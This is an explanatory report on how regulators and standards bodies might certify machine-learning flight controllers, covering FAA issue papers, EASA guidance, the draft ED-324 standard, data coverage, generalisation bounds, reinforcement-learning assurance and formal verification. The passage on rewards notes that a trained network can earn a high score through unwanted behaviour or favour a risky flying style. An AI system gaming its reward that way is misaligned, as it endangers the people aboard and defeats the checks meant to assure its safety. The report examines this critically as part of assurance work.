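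Getting the networks onto the processor took some manual work. The team always had to alter the exported file before the code-generating programs would accept it. None of those programs supported the type of layer in the weight estimator, so engineers rebuilt that network by hand in another tool. Each conversion could introduce a mistake, so the final comparison of outputs is necessary. Changing the processor later would mean repeating part of the work. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance any change to the flight platform requires an analysis of which evidence the company has to produce again.

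The method compares outputs on only a sample of inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the margin holds for every input. Both of their networks also only estimate a quantity, whereas a flight controller's outputs affect its next inputs. Differences about as small as those that easily passed their test turned some of Lockheed Martin's simulated dogfight wins into losses. Small differences probably matter less in a pitch controller, because it measures the result of each command a fraction of a second later and corrects for it. The applicant would still need to test the complete control loop with the real flight computer in it.

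### Inputs that nobody has tried

With all four remedies in place, the network is as repeatable as a conventional program, and an engineer can find its response to any input by running it. DO-178C lists exhaustive input testing among its alternative methods, but six inputs with 1,000 possible values each make 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take about 32,000 years to test at a million per second.

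Conventional software also has too many possible inputs to test them all, but engineers can read it. If the control law uses the same gain K₁ from 200 to 250 knots, testing both ends and reading the formula give good evidence of what it will do at 225. Nobody can read a neural network's command at 225 knots from its weights, and correct commands at 224 and 226 do not guarantee a correct one at 225.

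## Agreeing with the regulator how a learned system can comply

When an accepted standard does not fit a design, the applicant and the regulator can agree on another means of compliance for that project. The FAA records the agreement in an issue paper, which sets out the problem, both sides' positions and the conclusion. EASA uses a certification review item. Neither document changes the rule itself. The FAA expects its existing rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for fixed networks, because they require a system to perform its intended function and keep failures within limits, however engineers built it. But applicants lack an accepted way to show that a network meets those rules.

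In December 2026, applicants had a workable method of showing compliance for a network that gives advice, and most of a method for a network whose failure would be classed as major. Nobody had agreed a method for a network at design assurance level (DAL) A.

### An issue paper for a cruise-level adviser

The best-documented agreement concerns Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the small DAL D network that suggests a cruising altitude in place of a heavier conventional program. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial so that the company and the FAA could concentrate on what evidence a network needs.

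Collins opened the process with a white paper on three subjects:

- **Design and purpose.** The paper described the network's architecture, its intended use and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work.
- **Training.** Collins explained where the data came from, how its engineers selected them, and which tools and settings they used.
- **Results.** Tests showed that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and the criteria for an advisory function.

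The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not give the accuracy figures that Collins supplied, so outsiders cannot tell what level of accuracy the FAA accepted.

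In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained network. It expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the installed network meets them. The table applies the six characteristics to the Collins function and to a network trained by reinforcement learning for the inner loop of a regional jet. The two right-hand columns are illustrations, not FAA findings.

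| Characteristic | Cruise-level network | Inner-loop network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: how closely outputs match the expected ones | Compare with the conventional program | No expected command to compare with |
| Behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain | Outside it, the equipment can show no recommendation | Outside it, something still has to move the elevator |
| Expected error in use | Estimate from the same comparisons | No agreed definition of an error |
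| Statistical confidence in the output | Run as many comparisons as necessary | Depends on how well the simulator matches flight |
| Sensitivity to small changes of input | A different level, at the cost of some fuel | Possible oscillation |
| Completeness of the data | A few slowly changing quantities | Many fast combinations of speed, attitude and gusts |

Collins had the advantage of a conventional program that could supply the right answer for any input. Reinforcement learning is most useful when no such program exists. A company could train an inner-loop network to imitate a slower conventional controller and use that controller as the reference, but the network would probably not fly better than the controller.

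In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA names three uses of AI it hopes to learn from: replacing a calculation that is too slow to run in flight, recognising features in an image, and building a picture of the surroundings. The Collins network belongs to the first group, and an imitation controller might too. A controller that discovered its own way of flying through trial and error fits none of them.

An issue paper applies to one project, so another company can cite the Collins agreement as a precedent but has to negotiate its own. The FAA may want different evidence if the function is more critical.

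### The FAA's missing policy

The FAA planned to turn these individual agreements into general policy. The roadmap set out four steps:

1. A policy statement, due in draft in late 2024, would tell applicants to declare any use of AI and discuss a path to certification early. It would also explain that the FAA would take part directly in AI projects because the technology is novel.
2. A policy memo, due in draft at the same time, would list points for the FAA and the applicant to discuss and record in an issue paper.
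3. Position papers, due in early 2026, would state settled policy for particular uses, based on several issue papers.
4. Advisory circulars, harmonised with other regulators, would follow at no stated date.

Neither of the drafts planned for 2024 seems to have become public. The FAA's web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, updated on 28 September 2026, listed no drafts, and there is no sign of a published final version. The FAA may still have written them, since a comment period could have closed earlier or the agency could have shared the text privately with applicants. Either way, a company planning an application has no published FAA policy on AI to cite. The position papers were always going to be difficult, because they need several issue papers on similar uses and few besides Collins's are publicly known.

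The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automated tasks into four categories, according to whether the pilot has to supervise the automation and can take over the task. It covers both conventional and learned systems, so it does little to settle what evidence a learned system needs. For example, if the pilot of a fly-by-wire jet has no separate way to stabilise the aircraft, the jet's inner control loop seems to count as "autonomous" whether engineers wrote the control law or trained it.

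Companies outside AI also have to wait while the FAA settles novel features one at a time. A US House bill (Office of Rep. Nehls, 2026) would have the FAA create stable policy, as far as practicable, on subjects that commonly come up in issue papers. The bill covers type certification in general.

### EASA's levels and its guidance

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's approach as applications first and EASA's as standards first. EASA wrote general guidance before it had approved any learned system, and classified AI by how much the human still does. Its current definitions appear in a paper it presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026).

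| Level | Role of the AI | Example on a regional jet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting recorded engine data |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Recommending a cruising level |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Choosing headings for the autopilot while the crew watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing with nobody able to take over |

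A learned inner loop is hard to classify. The crew oversees the flight, which suggests Level 2, but no pilot can check commands that arrive tens of times a second, which suggests Level 3. The DAL still comes from the hazard assessment, not from the level. A Level 2 system can be as dangerous as a Level 3 one if the crew has no time to intervene. In its September paper, EASA warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

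Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, is EASA's main guidance for applicants. It runs to 283 pages and covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. For a cruise-level adviser, the company would work through these tasks:

1. Describe the system, its users and its operating conditions, and decide its level.
2. Assess safety and information security, and answer a set of ethics questions.
3. Provide learning assurance, meaning planned activities which show that the data, training and testing support the performance claimed.
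4. Make the results understandable, in one form for engineers and investigators and in another for pilots, and record data in service.
5. Design the system around its users, and add safety measures for the risk that remains where nobody can fully explain the network.

The ethics questions range from human oversight to diversity and environmental well-being. The FAA left ethics out of its roadmap and deals with bias only where it affects safety. Its example is a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

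EASA states that the concept paper is not yet definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. The paper gains force for a particular project when EASA refers to it in a certification review item. EASA's special condition on machine-learning systems, SC-AI-01, also prescribes the paper's first edition, which covered Level 1.

EASA's initial limits exclude DAL A and B and allow only supervised learning before installation. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques. An applicant cannot avoid the DAL limit by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because the network has to meet the full requirements of its assigned level.

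The company would have to both retrain the inner-loop network by supervised learning and confine it to a DAL C function, because reinforcement learning and the controller's need for DAL A would each disqualify it.

On 3 June 2026 EASA published a draft of the next edition, Proposed Issue 3. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 AI and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic instead of data. EASA (2026) called the draft "an important vector of exploration" and invited comments until 12 August. The announcement did not lift the limit on DAL A and B. A company that uses reinforcement learning can now take the questions EASA intends to ask into account during design, though they are still only in draft.

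### Proposed European rules

EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, and in aviation EASA applies them through its own regulations. EASA therefore published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover assurance, human factors and ethics.

According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal applies to Level 1 and 2 systems but not Level 3. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

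The specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each part of aviation, presumably by connecting them to codes such as CS-25 for large aeroplanes. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan described the second as still to come. An applicant can read the proposed specifications as a guide to EASA's thinking, but EASA could change them and cannot yet certify an aircraft against them.

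The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants EASA to stay strict. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that calling a system "AI" does not mean that less control or understanding of it is possible or necessary.

### The first approval, forecast for 2025

Forecasts have put EASA close to its first AI approval for about two years. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024), Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, said the framework made a Level 1 certification possible in 2025. In another article, Dubois wrote that approvals for runway-overrun warnings and traffic detection might come within 12 months. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

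EASA does not appear to have issued such an approval. When it listed its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it included the concept papers, the proposed rules, a research project on machine learning and a survey on ethics. It mentioned no approval, though a first one would have been an obvious item to include.

In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reported that Embraer's runway-overrun warning system had gained European certification for its E2 jets. This certificate could be mistaken for the forecast one, since it covers the kind of function Dubois named, on the aircraft family that includes the E195-E2. But conventional software can estimate a stopping distance from speed, position and braking, so the certificate is not evidence that EASA has approved machine learning.

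The delay also matters because EASA's guidance will remain largely untested until a project has gone all the way through it. All the forecasts were for systems that help a pilot, well below the level of a flight controller.

### Seven years on a joint standard

DO-178C works internationally because the FAA and EASA both accept it. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is drafting an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

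EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* records that the committee was to deliver its statement of concerns within six months. The committee published it in April 2021, and a shared vocabulary followed in December 2024. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that SAE's first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day public consultation that August, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

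The standard was not published in June. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the committee next meets on 7 December. A companion document of worked examples, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, now has a target of June 2027.

The standard adds a stage between designing the system and writing the software. This stage covers the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models and the data processing they need. The company derives the constituent's requirements from the system, prepares the data, and trains and verifies the model. It then writes the software under DO-178C as usual and checks that the installed version still performs like the trained one. This avoids rewriting standards that already work.

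The first edition of the standard will cover only fixed networks trained by supervised learning, at DAL C and D. A company has to complete its hazard assessment first, and cannot use the standard if the assessment assigns a level higher than DAL C. The committee says these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Another reason is that its members could not agree on initial guidance for DAL A or B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

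The standard will not cover reinforcement learning until its second edition. By June 2027, the committee plans to have analyzed what the first edition lacks for this type of training. A published standard for reinforcement learning therefore seems unlikely before 2028.

Both regulators take part in the committee, and both have reservations about its draft. EASA worried mainly that the standard would not be ready in time to support its AI rules. Comments on the first proposed rules closed in March 2026 with the standard still unfinished. EASA also said it would recognise the standard only if it served air traffic control as well as aircraft, covered the whole path from data to installed model, and reflected a wide range of industry experience.

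The FAA's deeper objection is that the draft puts too much emphasis on how a company develops a network and too little on evaluating the finished product. DO-178C also relies heavily on process, but a reviewer can read the resulting code. With a network, a company could follow every step carefully and still end up with weights that produce a bad command in some rare state. The concern is therefore well founded, although the draft does require the company to verify the trained model against performance requirements. Evaluating only the finished network would not be enough either, because nobody can test it for billions of hours.

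If the FAA and EASA adopt different methods, an applicant may have to produce two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, warn that the extra cost would probably keep machine learning off aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the United States and the EU recognise each other's certification findings. The agencies also differ on vocabulary. EASA's guidance calls Level 2 "human–AI teaming", while the FAA asks designers to avoid the word "teaming" because it makes a tool sound like a person.

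### An argument in place of the objectives

For more critical functions, the FAA has paid for research into alternatives. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, which suggests that the existing ones left large gaps.

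One candidate is to argue from the three overarching properties, called intent, correctness and innocuity. Paul, Prince and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical system at the highest assurance level in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026). Most of the team works for GE Aerospace. The FAA sponsored the report but does not treat it as policy.

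The imaginary system keeps an aircraft on the centreline of the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. A neural network for each camera estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management computer combines the three estimates, and the autopilot steers. A wrong estimate could send the aircraft off the runway at high speed, so the team assumed DAL A whether or not a pilot could override the system.

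The team used an existing network trained on about 179,000 flight simulator images, each shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. On the test images, its squared error was four to six times larger at night than in the other lighting conditions.

The safety argument has three parts.

- **Intent.** The requirements capture what the users want, and the training data suit the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.
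- **Correctness.** The network meets its requirements, both as trained and as installed, on test data kept separate from the development data.
- **Innocuity.** The company identifies every way in which the network could contribute to a hazard, and covers each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that uses its output.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest property to show for AI, and engineers cannot always trace parts of a network back to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore count any output that could lead to a hazard as a failure condition, even if it is a wrong answer to an ordinary image from a network working exactly as trained. They accept that such answers will sometimes occur, so other equipment has to catch them. In their example, the flight management computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

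That requirement would miss cases where all three networks make the same mistake, perhaps on a runway surface missing from their training images. Paul and colleagues present the redundant cameras as a simple example, not a finished design. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove a company has found every failure condition.

The report does not prescribe how to estimate a network's probability of failure, test whether the data represent the real conditions, or detect a wrong output in flight. These are the main things a regulator would need to know before accepting a catastrophic failure condition at one in a billion flight hours. The approach gives a company a clear structure for its case and makes gaps easier to see, but the company still has to find the evidence.

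The network in the example only estimates a position, and conventional software does the steering, so it is not a learned controller. The arguments also cover only supervised learning.

### What is available for a DAL A controller

The table shows how the current methods would apply to different designs for the regional jet, given the hazard ratings each design would probably receive.

| Design | DAL | EASA | FAA | ED-324, first edition |
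|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network advises on cruising level; supervised learning | D | Concept Paper Issue 2, through a review item | Issue paper, with Collins as a precedent | Covered once published |
| Network sets autopilot targets in cruise only; supervised learning | C | Concept Paper Issue 2, through a review item | Issue paper, with no known precedent | Covered once published |
| Network guides the aircraft down to the runway; supervised learning | A or B | Excluded at first | Issue paper, with no known precedent | Excluded |
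| Network replaces the inner loop; reinforcement learning | A | Excluded by DAL and by training method | Issue paper, with no known precedent | Excluded by DAL and by training method |

The FAA has not formally barred a learned controller at DAL A, and an applicant could ask for an issue paper on an inner-loop network. The applicant would then have to propose the whole method of compliance, including what counts as a correct command, how to bound the failure rate and what evidence replaces traceability. The FAA would have no standard or earlier case to judge the proposal against. Even if the FAA accepted it, the applicant might be unable to sell the jet in Europe.

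The roadmap's July 2024 estimate of three to five years for common methods at high criticality would put them between mid-2027 and mid-2029. The joint committee has taken seven years to nearly finish a standard for DAL C and D, so the later end of that range looks more realistic, and even that may be optimistic for reinforcement learning.

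## Showing that the training covered the conditions of flight

Nobody can tell from a network's weights whether its training prepared it for the flights it will make, so the applicant has to show this in other ways, which is the purpose of learning assurance. EASA's 2024 concept paper excludes the regional jet's inner loop for now, but it describes in detail the evidence a regulator would want. The draft joint standard follows a similar outline.

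### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. For machine learning, EASA joins two Vs into a W. In the left-hand V the company trains and checks the network, and in the right-hand V it builds the network into the aircraft and checks it again. For the jet's pitch controller, the steps would be:

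1. Write requirements for the network, including its operational design domain.
2. Write requirements for the data, then collect, label and clean them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train the network on the training set, and use the validation set to compare versions.
4. Measure the chosen network on the test set, which played no part in training.
5. Freeze the weights and convert the network into a program for the flight computer.
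6. Run the test set again on the flight computer, then test the network with the real sensors connected.
7. Go back over the evidence and confirm that the data covered the declared conditions and the tests covered every requirement.

The engineers will repeat parts of this process many times, and a poor result in step 4 may mean they have to collect more data. EASA warns that going back in this way can invalidate the test set. Engineers who change a network because of its test results are, in effect, training it on the test set, so they may need a new one.

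EASA prepared for this guidance in two joint studies with Daedalean, which makes the traffic detector. The first was published in March 2020 and, according to EASA's report on the second, examined whether a company can guarantee a network's performance, among other things. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, the first study showed that neural networks were feasible in safety-critical applications, and the second covered the right-hand half of the W. The studies' examples were a camera system that guides an aircraft to the runway, and the traffic detector. Both systems report what a camera sees but do not fly the aircraft.

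### Declaring the conditions

The applicant starts with the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system, here the jet's pitch control, will operate. The operational design domain is a more detailed list for the network alone, and can include conditions such as sensor noise. EASA allows the network's range to be narrower than the system's where the network doesn't perform well enough, or occasionally wider if training beyond a limit improves performance. The limits can also depend on each other. The values below are illustrative.

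| Condition | Pitch control system | Network | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 110 to 320 knots | 100 to 340 knots | Extra training improves performance near the limits |
| Flaps | Any setting | Full flap only below 180 knots | Full flap at high speed could damage the wing |
| Ice on the wings | Yes | None | The simulator models ice poorly |

The last row would be a problem for the company, because regional jets have to fly in icing conditions. Another control law would have to take over whenever ice formed, and a sensor would have to detect the ice in time.

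EASA's June 2026 draft calls these declared domains a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters. The company cannot trace an elevator command to a requirement, but it can show that it had prepared the network for the conditions in which the command was given. This is weaker evidence than traceability, which explains why the software gives a command.

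EASA does not say which tools or methods an applicant should use to define the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the applicant describes the system's users and purpose, defines the operational domain, breaks the system into functions, and then derives the network's conditions from these. The team, mostly from the German Aerospace Center, tried the method on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress very large tables. The method produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts at the same task.

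A more detailed list of flight conditions helps engineers collect the right data, but it does not show that nothing is missing. Some of the Delft racing drone's crashes came from errors that its simulator left out. EASA expects subject experts to review the list, so the applicant depends on the experts noticing any missing condition.

### A trillion combinations

The data requirements cover where each record came from, how accurate it is, who labelled it and whether anything could have corrupted it. The data must also be complete and representative, which is harder to achieve.

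A complete data set has examples from every part of the operational design domain. EASA suggests dividing each variable into bands and counting the examples in each combination of bands. The pitch controller's six inputs, which include airspeed and pitch rate, give the first six variables. Six more conditions affect how the aircraft responds, even though the network does not measure them: weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, bank angle, thrust and vertical gusts. Ten bands for each of the twelve variables give

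10¹² = 1,000,000,000,000 combinations

Twelve flight variables with ten possible values each give a trillion combinations. An aircraft that recorded 50 examples a second and never repeated a combination would need 634 years to record them all. Adding ice thickness as a thirteenth variable would make it 6,340 years. Many combinations are impossible, such as full flap at 300 knots, but even if 99.9 per cent were, a billion of the original trillion would remain. Real flights also spend most of their time in a few combinations, such as steady cruise.

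The applicant therefore has to argue that the data cover the domain without listing every combination. One physical argument is that, away from the stall, an aircraft's response changes smoothly with speed and weight, so an example at one combination is also evidence about nearby ones. This argument is weaker for the network, because its formula can change abruptly between two nearby inputs.

Another approach is to cover the variables two at a time. In the final check, EASA expects the company to evaluate performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", where ODD stands for operational design domain. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bands, for a total of 6,600. Each test covers one combination from each of the 66 pairs, so a few hundred well-chosen tests could cover them all.

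But some dangers arise only when three conditions occur together, such as low airspeed, full flap and a centre of gravity far back. Any three variables have 1,000 combinations of bands, and 200 tests can cover at most 200 of them. The company could meet the requirement for pairs and still never test the dangerous combination.

Representative data contain each condition about as often as it occurs in service. Engineers can check this for one variable with a standard test such as chi-square, which compares the share of examples in each band with the expected share. Representativeness often conflicts with completeness. If severe windshear occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, a representative set of 1,000 hours will probably contain none, while a complete set needs many examples. The company can collect extra windshear data and correct for the excess by importance sampling, but this again depends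 on knowing how rare windshear is.

EASA would ideally like the test set to come from real flights, with synthetic data added for cases such as flight at or beyond the aircraft's limits. Learned controllers have shown their largest advantage over conventional ones near those limits, so the applicant would have the least real data for the conditions where a learned controller could help most.

EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on how to meet such requirements. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. They tested methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and reproducing the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no method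 they tried could isolate even a few of them. The methods gave no useful results on the speech data.

One method EASA lists compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that an engineer can look for gaps on a plot. This quickly reveals large gaps, but reducing twelve variables to two can easily hide small ones. Galibert and colleagues concluded that no single method is enough and that experts have to interpret the results. A regulator would therefore have to judge the experts' reasoning as well as the numbers.

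### From test results to flights nobody has made

A network generalises if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that in test flights, Daedalean's landing system identified both runways that were in its training data and runways that were not. EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how far the error in service can differ from the error during development.

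The simplest bound comes from a separate test set. Suppose an error means an elevator command more than half a degree away from the right one. Hoeffding's inequality, the bound that Levy and Perl used, has a two-sided form that gives the number of independent samples as

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin and α is the accepted chance that the true error rate lies outside it. To fix the rate to within 0.001 at 99.9 per cent confidence, the company needs

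ln(2000) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 3.8 million samples

If the network errs on 0.5 per cent of the test set, the company can say that its true error rate is between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent. A margin ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many samples.

At 50 commands a second, a jet produces 3.8 million samples in 21 hours. But the formula requires independent samples, which flight data rarely provide. The aircraft's state hardly changes in a fiftieth of a second, and its weight, the weather and the crew stay much the same for a whole flight. The table shows how many independent samples the A321XLR's 900 hours of test flying would provide under three assumptions about how often a flight produces a new one.

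| A new independent sample every | Samples in 900 hours | Margin at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fiftieth of a second | 162 million | 0.015 percentage points |
| Minute | 54,000 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Two-hour flight | 450 | 9 percentage points |

The data are the same in each row, but the margin grows 600-fold. Even the margin in the last row may be too small, because test flights often use the same few aircraft and airfields.

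Dependence between records can also spoil the split between training and test sets. EASA states that the test set should share no data point with the other sets. Engineers can meet that condition by assigning records to the sets at random, but almost every test record will then come from within a second of a training record, so a network that has only memorised its training data will seem to generalise. Assigning whole flights to one set or the other is safer, and assigning whole aircraft or seasons is safer still.

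Reusing a test set weakens the result too. If the company tests 100 candidate networks on the same set and wants the margin to hold for whichever one it picks, it needs 6.1 million samples instead of 3.8 million.

A bound of this kind also doesn't show when the errors happen. A network that errs on 0.1 per cent of its commands errs for about seven seconds in a two-hour flight. Those errors might go unnoticed if they were small and scattered, but they could cause a crash if they came consecutively just before touchdown. Galibert and colleagues raise the same concern about a system with 95 per cent accuracy, whose safety depends on how the other 5 per cent are distributed.

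Theorists have tried to avoid the need for a large test set by calculating a bound from the training itself. One formula that EASA quotes is

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

The gap is the difference between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in service, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. Setting d to 4,673, the number of weights and constants in the small pitch controller, is probably too low, but even then a million training examples would only limit the gap to 17 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take about 81 billion examples.

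EASA accepts that bounds for neural networks are often too large unless the company has an unreasonable amount of data, and it suggests using a large test set in the meantime. The MLEAP results were somewhat better, with bounds that were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. Galibert and colleagues, who chose those bounds, also warn that some published measures of generalisation get worse as real performance improves. The jet's small network might be simple enough for a useful bound, but calculating it would require a set of right answers, which reinforcement learning does not have.

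### Checking again in the aircraft

In the right-hand V, engineers rerun the test set on the flight computer and explain any difference from the earlier results. EASA also expects tests with noisy inputs, inputs outside the declared domain, and inputs found by deliberately searching for ones that cause errors in the network. Engineers then repeat the requirement tests with the network on the flight computer, and again with the neighbouring equipment attached, including the sensors that supply the network's inputs.

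The FAA's six characteristics apply to the network that results, however the company developed it. A company could use much of the same evidence for both regulators:

- The test set gives the precision, the expected error and the statistical confidence.
- Repeating the tests with slightly altered inputs gives the sensitivity.
- The count of examples across the operational design domain gives the completeness of the data.
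- Tests inside and outside that domain give the behaviour.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA counts the network's output as intended behaviour inside the operational design domain and as unintended behaviour outside it. A strange command in ordinary flight would then appear only as an error in the statistics. The FAA also expects the data to cover all valid inputs, because the data define what the network is meant to do. Where the data have a gap, the company has no specification, and its tests have nothing to compare the network's output with.

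### When a simulator replaces the data

Reinforcement learning has no data set for an inspector to examine, so the assurance has to cover the simulator, the reward and the way the network explores.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's June 2026 draft, which adds reinforcement learning, applies the tests of correctness, completeness and representativeness to training scenarios as well as data. In the draft, EASA also accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within limits. For the pitch controller, a scenario might be an approach at a certain weight, with a gust of a certain strength at a certain height. A list of scenarios has the same problem as a data set, with a trillion combinations to cover.

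*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, University of York, 2025) describes a more detailed method called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about supervised learning, by applying the usual data requirements to the simulator. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating conditions, and give the network the same kind of inputs as the real sensors do. Training must also return to rare states often enough.

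Three plans replace the three data sets. The training plan describes how the network will learn, and the internal test plan how its developers will test it. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see until they have finished. This preserves some of the value of an unseen test set.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials with everything in random positions. The independent team ran 500 more random trials, then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

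| Requirement | Developers' random trials | Independent random trials | Started near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of trials | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of trials | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. The team advised revising the plans. The example is a good argument for hidden, targeted tests, but the passes are weaker evidence than they look. A result of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials could easily come from a vehicle whose true rate is 59 per cent. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, so many missions could have exceeded it even though the average was 15.5.

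The reward is harder to inspect than a simulator, because it replaces the written requirement. Imrie and colleagues want the company to record the reward in the development log and judge safety by other measures, since a network can earn a high score through unwanted behaviour, such as driving a vehicle everywhere in reverse. Mistakes are also easy to make. The paper's printed formula subtracts a negative penalty for collisions, which would reward them, and its formal safety properties swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. These are presumably printing errors, since the trained vehicle mostly avoided the obstacle, but in a certification project a reviewer would have to catch them.

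A correct reward can still make a bad trade. Suppose that a crash costs the pitch controller 1,000 points, and that a more aggressive style of flying gains 0.01 points per flight but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. The expected cost of the crash is

1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 points

so training will favour the aggressive style. At a chance of one in a billion, the penalty would have to exceed 10 million points to change the result. Even then, the network would have to fly about a billion simulated flights to experience one such crash, so in practice it would never learn to avoid it.

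The controller's actions also affect which states the aircraft enters. Suppose the company has 1,000 hours of recordings from a conventional controller that never lets the nose rise above 20 degrees. The recordings contain no examples of recovery from 30 degrees, but a learned controller might raise the nose that far. Retraining changes which states the aircraft enters again, so a test set recorded with the old network may no longer represent flights with the new one.

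Errors can also build up. If a network has probability ε of making an error on each command and recovers at once, it makes εT errors on average over T commands. If its first error instead takes the aircraft into unfamiliar states where every later command is wrong, the average is about εT²/2. With one error in a million commands and 3,000 commands a minute, these averages are 0.003 and 4.5 wrong commands over one minute. Real cases would fall somewhere between the two, and a test that scores commands individually cannot show where.

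Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend judging sequences of actions. For the jet, the natural sample would be a whole simulated flight, flown by the network itself with random weather, weight and faults. These flights would be independent, because the company can draw new conditions for each one. At 100 times real speed, 10,000 copies of the simulator could fly 3.8 million two-hour flights in under eight hours. But the company would still need real flights, which are few and seldom independent, to show that the margin also holds outside the simulator.

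## Proving properties of the network mathematically

Testing a network at 224 and 226 knots doesn't guarantee how it will behave at 225. Formal verification can provide a guarantee because it covers every input in a specified region. An engineer specifies the region and the property to prove, which is that the network never gives a certain output there. A program called a verifier searches the region for an input that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample and the property is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. On hard problems, it may run out of time before doing either.

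### Splitting a network into cases

Suppose a toy controller has one input x, the change in pitch rate that the pilot wants, between −2 and 2 degrees per second. It has two neurons, a and b, of the same kind as those in the small pitch controller:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

elevator command = a − b

The engineer wants a proof that the command never exceeds 1.5 degrees. A quick method works out each neuron's range separately. Since a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, the command is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, because a = 2 and b = 0 never happen at the same x. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron is on (passing on its sum) or off (passing on zero). In each case the network is a linear formula.

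| Neuron a | Neuron b | Values of x | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
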